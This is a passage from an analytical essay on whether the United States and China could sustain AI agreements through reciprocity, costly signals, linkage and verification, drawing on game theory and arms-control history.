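With Axelrod's numbers, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so δ^*k*, the weight a state gives to payoffs at the moment of discovery, must be at least 0.5. This requires a δ of at least 0.50 if the rival discovers the breach after one period, 0.84 if discovery takes four periods, and 0.94 if it takes twelve. A government that gives each month's payoffs 0.9 of the weight of the previous month's will keep the agreement if its rival can find a breach within six months, but not if discovery takes seven.

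Slow detection makes reciprocity fail even between governments that want it to work. Governments also only partly control how much weight future cooperation carries in their decisions. If an election or an unrelated dispute has a 3 percent chance each month of ending the agreement, the monthly discount factor δ cannot exceed 0.97, however patient the leaders are.

A cheat might also win outright before anyone can answer. Let *w* be the probability that this happens during the hidden months, and suppose that the winner goes on collecting T for ever. The condition becomes

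δ^*k*(1 − *w*) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Periods before discovery | δ needed if *w* = 0 | δ needed if *w* = 25% | δ needed if *w* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The government with a monthly weight of 0.9 could tolerate a six-month delay when there was no chance of outright victory. At *w* = 25 percent it can tolerate three months, and at 40 percent only one. Once *w* reaches 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough. A government can therefore rely on reciprocity only if it believes that it would find a breach fairly soon and would still be able to respond. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly tend to doubt that a government could still respond. If they are right, punishment would come too late, so an agreement would have to stop the dangerous work from starting.

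The shared danger of a race makes restraint easier to sustain. If mutual racing is so risky that P is −3 instead of 1, a cheat has more to lose from being found out, and a δ of only 0.89 is enough to sustain restraint with a twelve-month delay in detection. But racing for ever would also hurt the victim more, so the cheat may doubt that the victim would carry out its threat to do so.

### False alarms

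Real monitoring will produce false alarms, and under strict reciprocity a single one can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose states A and B both play tit for tat, and A's analysts wrongly conclude that B has cheated. A races in the next round. B retaliates in the round after that, but by then A has returned to restraint because it saw B hold back. The two keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second error can restore mutual restraint or lock both into racing.

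If errors keep happening at random, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players spend on average a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average payoff falls to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25. A lower error rate delays the first error but does not change this long-run average. If each state misreads the other in 1 percent of monthly checks, the first error comes after about four years on average. At 5 percent, it comes after about ten months.

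Knight and colleagues tested this in their rerun of Axelrod's tournament by flipping 1 percent of moves at random. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves. Borufsen's program, with its escape routines, now finished ahead of tit for tat, in tenth place. They add that the test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs had they known about the noise.

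Wu and Axelrod compared three remedies for noise in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A generous player lets some breaches go unanswered. A contrite player that has cheated by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. A Pavlov player abandons reciprocity and switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

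Axelrod's payoffs imply a limit on generosity. A state that cheats for one round and then behaves gains 2 in that round, and loses 3 in the next if its rival retaliates. If the rival forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so occasional cheating is worthwhile when *g* is above 1/3. A very patient state can overlook up to one apparent breach in three without inviting more. But this assumes that a single breach does limited damage, which is a reason to prefer agreements made of small pieces.

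Contrition can help after an accidental violation. If an American company started a forbidden training run without Washington's knowledge, the government could admit it and let China do a comparable amount of work before both returned to the limits. Contrition does not help after a false alarm, because the accused state has nothing to be sorry for and sees the retaliation as unprovoked. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, so their results apply less to errors in reading the other side's actions. To deal with those errors, the two governments probably need evidence that both can examine before either responds. Verification is therefore useful for clearing a wrongly accused state as well as for catching violations.

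### What counts as an equal answer

To reply in kind, a state needs some idea of what counts as equal. Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equivalent value, as in a treaty under which each side scraps the same number of missiles. In diffuse reciprocity, equivalence is defined less strictly, and the partner may be a whole group. Members do their part because they accept an obligation and expect the group to keep working, like friends who take turns paying for dinner without keeping accounts.

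Specific reciprocity suits rivals because it requires less trust and makes it obvious when one side has stopped reciprocating. Its weakness is that each side tends to overrate its own concessions, a problem Keohane discusses as biased equivalence. Suppose each government values the other's concessions at only 80 percent of their true worth and replies with what it considers a match. The second concession is then 0.8 of the first, the third is 0.64, and after ten replies they have shrunk to about a tenth. Retaliation grows in the same way. If each side feels a blow as 25 percent heavier than it was and returns what it considers an equal one, the blows are about nine times as heavy after ten replies. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod advised returning slightly less than a full tit for tat. With a bias of 25 percent, each side would have to return no more than four-fifths of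 what it feels it received to stop the growth.

Diffuse reciprocity avoids these quarrels, but one side can exploit it for a long time before the other is sure. Détente between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s is a warning against expecting too much of it. Keohane cites Stanley Hoffmann's judgement that American policy failed in large part because it lacked modesty. For AI, diffuse reciprocity could probably start with matters where neither side wants to track who owes what, such as warning the other about a dangerous flaw or a stolen model, but limits on development would need specific reciprocity.

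Some safeguards shouldn't depend on reciprocity. If China stopped testing its models for help with biological weapons, the United States would only hurt itself by stopping too. Trade negotiators have a similar problem. Keohane quotes a director-general of the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, who thought it made no economic sense for a country to answer foreign barriers with its own. Delaying the opening of a market can still be worthwhile, though, if it induces others to open theirs. A government might similarly be tempted to hold back a safety rule it wants anyway, so as to have something to trade, but it would then go without the rule for as long as the bargaining lasted.

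### Osgood's graduated steps

Reciprocity can sustain restraint, but two states that are already racing will keep racing if each only copies the other's last move. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). His strategy, GRIT, uses graduated and reciprocated steps that one side begins on its own to reduce tension.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints Osgood's six rules. The side that starts announces each step publicly before taking it, describes it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites some response. It has to be sincere, because rivals and allies would soon notice a pretence. It varies the steps so that the rival cannot predict what comes next or when. For example, a cultural or scientific step might follow a military one in another part of the world. The early steps carry little risk, and later ones carry more only if the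 rival has responded. Finally, the side that starts keeps going for a considerable time even if the first steps bring no answer or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. Continuing in this way is a form of generosity, and the rule about risk limits how much that side can lose by it.

The best-known case came a year after the book, in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two governments had agreed to install a hotline, and the Soviets refrained from atmospheric tests while diplomats negotiated the test ban treaty. By autumn the exchange had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had worked better than Washington wanted, because the Soviets began to offer initiatives that the administration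 would have had to match. West Germany was also objecting more and more bitterly, and a US presidential election was coming.

This episode is weaker evidence for GRIT than it looks. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments only months before, so they might have come to terms anyway. Many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, and the treaty left underground testing legal. It is also unclear whether anyone was applying Osgood's ideas. A Belfer Center article reports that Kennedy knew the book. But Clinton St. Quarterly cites his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had not heard of GRIT until many years later and thought Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

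Later cases had mixed results. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing and he resumed in early 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts about a week later. By then the Cold War was nearly over, so the second case is weak evidence of how rivals behave when they are most suspicious. Experiments also give some reason for doubt. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Warner Wilson in which teams of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Wilson expected strategies that stopped retaliating after two or three rounds to win more cooperation than tit for tat, but they won less.

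### Signals that a pretender would not send

Gorbachev's test moratorium may have failed to persuade Washington because a hostile leader could have announced it too. Kydd (2000) argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Each can then make a gesture so risky that only a trustworthy state would think it worthwhile.

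Suppose that without reassurance both states race, which is worth 2 to each. A trustworthy state values mutual restraint at 4, so it would sacrifice up to 2 on a gesture that reassured its rival. A pretender wants its rival to hold back so that it can race alone, which is worth 3 to it, so it would sacrifice at most 1. If the gesture requires a sacrifice of 0.5, both types would make it, and the rival could not tell them apart. At 1.5, only the trustworthy state would make it, and at 2.5 neither would.

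The useful range, between 1 and 2 here, depends on how much a pretender could gain. If racing alone were worth 4 to it, it would sacrifice just as much as a trustworthy state, and no gesture could tell them apart. This is the same obstacle as a high *w* in the repeated game, because a chance of decisive victory makes deception very valuable. Good verification reduces the gain from deception, so honest states can reassure each other with smaller sacrifices. If early discovery cut the value of racing alone to 2.2, for example, any sacrifice greater than 0.2 would be convincing.

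Kydd applies his theory to the end of the Cold War. In his account, Gorbachev succeeded when he made real sacrifices, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack the West would have been unlikely to give up the territory he would attack from. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, emphasizes political risk at home. It argues that American officials believed a signal when the leader who sent it had visibly taken such a risk. On that view, a president who defied his own party to sign an AI agreement would be more convincing than one who gave up some AI chips.

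Offensive realists reply that states have to assume the worst, so no signal can reassure them. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and report strong support for it. This counts against the idea that signals can never overcome mistrust, but people in a laboratory are not risking their country's survival, and worst-case thinking should be strongest when survival is at stake.

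Accepting inspection may be the most natural costly signal in AI. A state only pretending to show restraint would lose its secret project, while an honest state would lose only some secrecy. But an honest state might also refuse inspection to protect military secrets, so the other side would learn much less from a refusal than from an acceptance.

### Matched steps on AI

An AI agreement would probably have to begin with the small steps that GRIT calls for and work up to the costly ones that Kydd calls for. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that when partners take turns doing each other favours, whoever moves first has to trust the other not to exploit them. Smaller steps require less trust.

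Suppose the United States and China could each make concessions that leave the giver 10 worse off and the other 30 better off. If both deliver, each gains 20. If they exchange everything at once, a state that gives nothing back gets 30, so it gains 10 by cheating and has nothing further to lose. If they instead divide the exchange into ten equal steps, each state gives up 1 and receives 3 at every step. A state that cheats at the first step gains 1 but forfeits the 18 it would have gained from the other nine. Cheating is worthwhile only at the tenth step, when no later steps remain. The two governments could avoid a fixed last step by leaving the series open-ended, for example by reviewing and extending the agreement every six months.

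The possible steps differ in what the first mover stands to lose.

| Possible step | First mover's loss if the other side does nothing | Can the first mover reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice of very large training runs | The rival learns something about its plans | Yes, by giving no further notice |
| Sharing a method for testing dangerous capabilities | Usually small, though the method may reveal what the capabilities are | No |
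| Pausing runs above a stated size for 90 days | Up to three months of progress | Yes, but the time is gone |
| Opening one data centre to a visit | Some secrets of that site | No, but it can refuse the next visit |
| Allowing the sale of a batch of advanced chips | The rival's computing power grows | No |

Giving notice and sharing test methods look like good first steps, because they require little sacrifice and the other side sees them at once. But because they require so little, they prove little about intentions. A pause is more convincing if the rival can confirm it instead of relying on an announcement. Chips are valuable and their arrival is easy to see, but the seller cannot take them back if the buyer stops cooperating, so they belong late in the series or in small batches.

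### Why equal measures are unequal when one side leads

Suppose the leading state has 100 units of compute and the follower has 40. If each gives up 10 units, the leader goes from having 2.5 times as much compute as the follower to having 3 times as much. If each gives up 10 percent, the ratio stays at 2.5 but the gap shrinks from 60 units to 54. The leader would therefore prefer that both give up the same number of units, and the follower would prefer that both give up the same percentage.

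States can similarly dispute whether the same terms restrain the leader and the follower equally. During a 90-day pause, a six-month lead shrinks if the follower can learn from the leader's published research and products. A ban on models more capable than the best existing one restricts the leader immediately, but the follower only once it has caught up. Disclosing the same information may also disadvantage the leader more, because its methods are more worth copying.

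Even identical inspections may protect the two states unequally. Suppose secret work would let the leader pull far ahead, so its T is 7, but would only let the follower draw level, so its T is 4. With R = 3, P = 1 and a monthly δ of 0.95, the condition for restraint holds only if a breach by the leader is detected within seven months, and a breach by the follower within 21. Inspections every twelve months would then deter the follower but not the leader. If the follower expected a breakthrough to let it overtake the leader, the numbers would be reversed. A fair agreement might therefore need unequal inspections, which would be hard to explain to the public in either state.

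The states can avoid some of these disputes by trading different kinds of concessions. The follower might accept more inspection in return for chips, and the leader might value the information from inspection more than the chip sales. Such trades extend the bargaining beyond AI safety.

### Linking AI to chips and trade

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on cooperation on another. In theory it helps when a state has little to lose from cheating on the first issue and a lot to lose from cheating on the second. Suppose that a state that cheats on an AI agreement gains 20 before discovery and loses 15 afterwards. On its own the agreement fails, because the state gains more than it loses by cheating. Suppose also that the state would gain 5 and lose 30 by cheating on a trade agreement. If a breach of either agreement ends both, the state gains 20 by cheating only on AI or 25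 by cheating on both at once, but loses 45 either way, so it keeps both agreements.

But linkage can also bring down an agreement that was working. If cheating on trade had brought a gain of 5 and a loss of only 6, the trade agreement would have survived alone. With the trade and AI agreements linked, cheating on both would bring a gain of 25 and a loss of 21, so both agreements would fail. Linkage backfires when the second agreement doesn't have enough slack to cover the shortfall in the first.

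Linkage also makes mistakes more damaging. In the first example, a state falsely accused over a training run would lose 45 instead of 15. A tariff dispute unrelated to AI could also end the safety arrangements, and governments may hold back safety measures to win concessions elsewhere, as Weisiger thinks they do with arms control. A softer form of linkage reduces these risks. A state that suspected an AI breach could delay one shipment or one tariff cut and leave the rest of the trade relationship alone until both sides had looked at the evidence.

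Chip sales are the obvious thing to link to China's restraint, because China wants chips and the United States can withhold them. But chips are also what an AI agreement would try to limit. Each shipment that rewards China's restraint adds to the computing power it could use in a later breach, and the threat to stop selling weakens as China's stock grows or its own factories catch up. Selling a continuing service, such as computing time in data centres outside China, would avoid part of this problem, because the supplier could cut Chinese companies off within days. China would recognise this, and would probably want something in return that it could withhold just as easily.

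## What each side must reveal, and which agreements keep that tolerable

Reciprocity deters cheating only if each side would discover a breach in time, and with AI that usually means letting the other side look inside. But inspectors who see enough to catch a violation may also learn how to attack a site, copy its technology or exploit a weakness. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

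The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle save much of that by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have produced. Scholars usually say that rivals don't do this because they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory, and would do so if that access did no other harm.

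### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A does the monitoring and state B might arm. In each round, A either takes a costly action against B, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers to settle their disputes. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If the investment fails, A detects it with probability τ (tau), which is higher if B is open to monitoring.

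Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may respond with war or an arms race. Under a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it detects no cheating. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − *k*

As before, δ is the weight a state gives to the next round. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

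With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *k* = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 3.3, A needs at least a 44 percent chance in each round of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If B's chance of success rises from 20 to 30 percent a round, A needs 83 percent. The faster cheating can succeed, the more closely the other side has to watch, which is a problem for agreements on AI if progress is as quick as some people expect.

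If A's satellites and spies can meet this requirement, the two states can make a closed deal, in which B admits no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, which must also ensure that what A learns from monitoring doesn't make attacking or outbuilding B more attractive than keeping the deal.

Suppose A's own intelligence gives it only a 20 percent chance of detection. A conflict would be worth 6.3 to A and 2.7 to B out of a total of 10, and would destroy the remaining 1. Monitoring shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A, because A would know better where to strike. Whether a deal exists depends on how large this shift is:

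| Gain to A in a conflict for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 51% | 65% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | No |

The numbers are invented, but the two requirements come from Coe and Vaynman. In the middle row, any detection rate between 51 and 65 percent meets both. In the bottom row, no rate is both high enough to deter B and low enough to keep B safe. The rate needed to deter B rises down the table because A has a better attack available, so it demands more for itself and can offer B less for complying.

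Their most surprising result, shown in the top row, is that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether B is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. If A learns of B's attempt to cheat as soon as it begins, A is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. In the previous section, reciprocity failed once a hidden breach had a 50 percent chance of bringing outright victory, because the breach stayed hidden for some time.

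The model leaves out some things that would matter for AI. In it, A never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman expect their results to survive a modest rate of false alarms, but a high rate would make any deal harder to sustain. They also count only information that would help in a conflict, while AI companies would worry about their trade secrets too.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the states choose to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of a bomb, requires visits to a few large plants that do little else. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require inspections of many military bases, because the work is quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing. The severity also depends on the state. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has fewer secrets to lose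 at an inspected site than one whose army runs everything.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq is one of three settings in which Coe and Vaynman test the theory. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. They argue, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hiding weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated it would learn how to reach him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans mostly did not see this danger, and they took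 the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. Inspection would have helped, and the Allies had already used it with some success to supervise Germany's disarmament. France insisted on it, but Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how little it had in its military stores. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French would have stopped believing that promise if they had seen how weak Britain was.

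The most useful comparison comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides accepted this and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

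These cases show that governments turn down inspections for fear of what they would reveal. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure reflects the size of the rivalries and doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In Iraq, the United States was trying to overthrow the regime and Saddam intended to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal might have failed even if inspections had been harmless. The INF comparison is more convincing because the two states and the weapon stayed the same while the inspections changed, although Gorbachev's rise to power between the two rounds may also have affected the outcome.

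The Soviet experience with the INF Treaty also suggests that governments can overstate the danger of inspection. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed it largely to hide waste and incompetence. AI laboratories and security agencies may have similar reasons to call something a vital secret when it is merely embarrassing, and often only they will be able to judge whether the claim is true.

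### How technology affects the trade-off

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe ask two more specific questions.

Monitoring has to be more intrusive when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. How hard that is depends on what the equipment looks like, whether developers make the military and civilian versions in the same way, how each is deployed, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other.

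The other question is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by how many jobs it does and how cheaply people can adopt it. An inspector who examines a technology that is used everywhere will also learn about much else, so deep integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the inspected state.

They scored 24 technologies on both scales, splitting some by period to get 29 cases:

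| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

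Nuclear power shows why inspections are easier to accept when a technology is narrowly used. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so only inspectors on site can check what it is doing. But they learn little there about the rest of the country's forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from its nuclear industry. It also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

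Satellites moved from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification. By the late 1970s, satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed.

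The two theories agree on the main point but sometimes explain the same event differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT I talks a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the missiles themselves, which the Soviets had begun to put in underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Both probably contributed. States could likewise make AI verification easier either by improving the instruments or by changing how they build and deploy what they want to check.

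### Is AI in the dead zone?

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that attempts to control it will face insurmountable obstacles. It does score badly on their criteria. Outsiders can hardly tell its military uses from its civilian ones. AI is also spreading through both the economy and the armed forces, and an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing.

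Their forecast seems right for an agreement that would allow civilian AI and ban military AI, but it is less convincing for limits that ignore this distinction. A ceiling on the size of training runs would apply to a bank, a university and an air force alike, so an inspector would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the powers between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could probably have checked compliance, but the economic damage might have been too great. A ceiling on training would also mean losing civilian benefits, though far smaller ones than a ban on motor vehicles would have.

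The dead zone also depends on how one defines the technology. AI in general has many uses, but only a few developers carry out the largest training runs, and they need many chips to do it. In this respect, the largest runs resemble uranium enrichment more than they resemble AI as a whole. The comparison will weaken if developers learn to train equally capable models on small, scattered clusters.

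Vaynman and Volpe also hold the means of monitoring constant to isolate the effect of the technology. But a better instrument can reduce what an inspection exposes, as the INF sensor did, and some researchers hope that confidential technical checks could do the same for computations. The five historical cases in the dead zone are too few to rule this out. One of them, biotechnology, even produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though the treaty has no means of verification.

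The history of satellites suggests that timing matters too, since states agreed on limits in space while satellites were still specialised but failed to agree on any once everyone depended on them. Inspections of frontier models will reveal more as armies and companies build those models into their daily work.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that states regulate the use of a technology in the dead zone instead of its possession. For AI, this could mean a rule against using it to attack hospitals or power grids. Such rules need little inspection because the victims can see the effects, although they may not be able to prove who caused them. However, the other side learns of a violation only after the damage, so these rules would offer little protection against a catastrophe that leaves no chance to respond.

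### Five families of agreement

States can agree on many things about AI besides limits. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge how well states could verify each, both as of mid-2025 and after five years of serious effort. Regulation has two rows because how well states could verify it depends on what they regulate.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in mid-2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
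|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring knowledge | Sharing what each knows about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transferring resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Preparing for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a dangerous computation | No | Maybe |
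| Regulating data centres | Rules on training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are limited politically by how much risk of misuse the sender will tolerate. The United States could easily confirm that a shipment of chips had reached China, but not that China would never use them against American interests. Pooled projects do better because the members run them together and can see what happens to their contributions. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched on security as well as trade.

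Rules on computations are harder to check because a state's chips could be doing almost anything. Rules on weapons are harder still to check, because weapons move and armed forces guard how they work. Harack and colleagues do not expect even the best available methods to remove the political objections to inspecting weapons.

They reached these verdicts on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover in detail. A method that works under these conditions should also work in easier ones.

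The "yes" for data centres is still optimistic in other ways, because it requires governments to pay for the work and let each other examine their hardware. It also requires a neutral data centre, which both sides would verify and control, to run checks on secret data that neither may see. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the security problems of such a building have no publicly known robust solution, and that much depends on whether one can be found. The five years assume serious effort, so verification may not be ready in 2030 without it.

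The agreements that states can already verify are mostly the ones that restrain them least. Governments may be tempted to begin at the easy end of the table, with shared knowledge and joint projects, which would fit the advice to start with small steps. But two governments could share all their findings about AI risks and still race each other to develop AI.

### Proving that something is not happening

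Regulation is also difficult because a state can easily show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one. A government could demonstrate a dangerous AI capability in an afternoon, but to show that no team in the country is working on one, it would have to open many sites to inspection.

Coe and Vaynman argue, contrary to some scholars, that inspectors in Iraq could have proved that the weapons programmes were over. The Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion, at modest cost, and permanent inspectors with access to every possible site could have done so before it. Proving a negative is therefore possible in principle, but it takes access that few governments would grant unless they had lost a war.

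Harack and colleagues describe how verification can work with less disclosure. States first declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors specific claims to check. The other side then uses intelligence as well as inspections to look for anything undeclared. Because computing power is finite, the more of it inspectors can match to permitted work, the less remains for anything forbidden.

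Suppose a country has a million known advanced chips and inspectors can account for the work of 97 percent of them. The other 30,000 might be enough for a secret frontier project, since the largest models of 2025 required only tens of thousands of leading chips. If inspectors could account for 99.9 percent, only 1,000 chips would remain, and such a project would take far longer. In either case, the accounting fails if the country has made or smuggled in chips that nobody has counted.

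How much monitoring a state needs depends on what the agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon matters less when each side already has many. Similarly, two countries that allow each other ten large AI training runs a year could tolerate some uncertainty about an eleventh. A complete halt to work on superintelligence, which some researchers propose, would require much more certainty, because one hidden project could undo it.

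### Safety research that rivals could share

Governments could also cooperate on AI safety before they accept any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of doing so. Joint research could speed up dangerous AI for everyone, since some safety techniques also improve performance. It could help the rival more than one's own side, or reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner could also misuse shared resources or hide a back door in software that both sides rely on.

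Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research against these risks. They consider verification methods and shared protocols (such as safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident) less challenging for rivals than the other two, though they don't call either safe. Verification research mostly confirms what a developer already claims about a system, so it usually adds little to what the system can do. For instance, a way of proving how much computing power a training run used would not help anyone train a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

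They expect shared infrastructure and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to be more difficult, though they do not advise against either. A side that receives computing power for safety experiments can also use it to train harmful systems. Evaluations can involve secrets. For example, a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge of such weapons.

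Even the easier areas have risks. A country that helps design a verification method might build in a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find faults in them. Governments can also push for standards that favour their own companies.

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons, and each superpower was safer if the other's warheads could not go off by mistake. American and Chinese researchers also already work together on AI safety. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American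 AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

There is a good case for beginning with verification research. An agreement on data centres would need the results anyway, and each side would probably trust a method more if it had helped develop it. But the ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is not independent of the Oxford work on verification, because Ben Harack, Robert Trager and others contributed to both papers.

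### Terms that limit exposure

Negotiators who have settled on what to limit can still reduce what each side has to reveal, most directly by making the claim under inspection as narrow as possible. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory, aircraft could carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. An AI agreement might similarly require each side to prove that no training run had exceeded a given size, but not to disclose the data, methods or purpose. However, a narrow claim is easier to evade, for instance by training several smaller models and combining them.

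States can also restrict when and where inspections take place. After the Korean War, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited its inspections in time and place. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence. Ending inspections made sense for missiles that both sides had destroyed, but it would work less well for AI because a state can use its chips for a forbidden purpose at any time.

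Exempting military sites from monitoring is a stronger form of protection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice because access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack, and Iran would probably have refused it. Imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

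The same exemption would be riskier for AI. Iran could do little towards a bomb at its bases without fissile material, which comes from plants that inspectors can watch. But a state could carry out a forbidden training run entirely inside a military data centre with enough chips. An exemption would therefore be tolerable only if the other side could confirm that exempt sites held too few chips for such a run.

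Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, so that a later inspection would reveal less. They also propose research into data centres built in containers, which an army could move to a secret location after inspectors had examined and sealed them. The inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were, so the inspection would not help the other side target them with missiles.

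Equal rights of inspection discourage spying, because a state that uses its inspectors as spies risks losing its own access to the other side. Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 lacked this protection, since they had to admit inspectors but had no right to send their own. Even with equal rights, inspections can expose one side more than the other. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their more open society already revealed much that the Soviet Union could hide, so they favoured inspections, while Moscow resisted them. The United States and China may divide in the same way, with China seeing more to lose from inspections and the United States more to gain.

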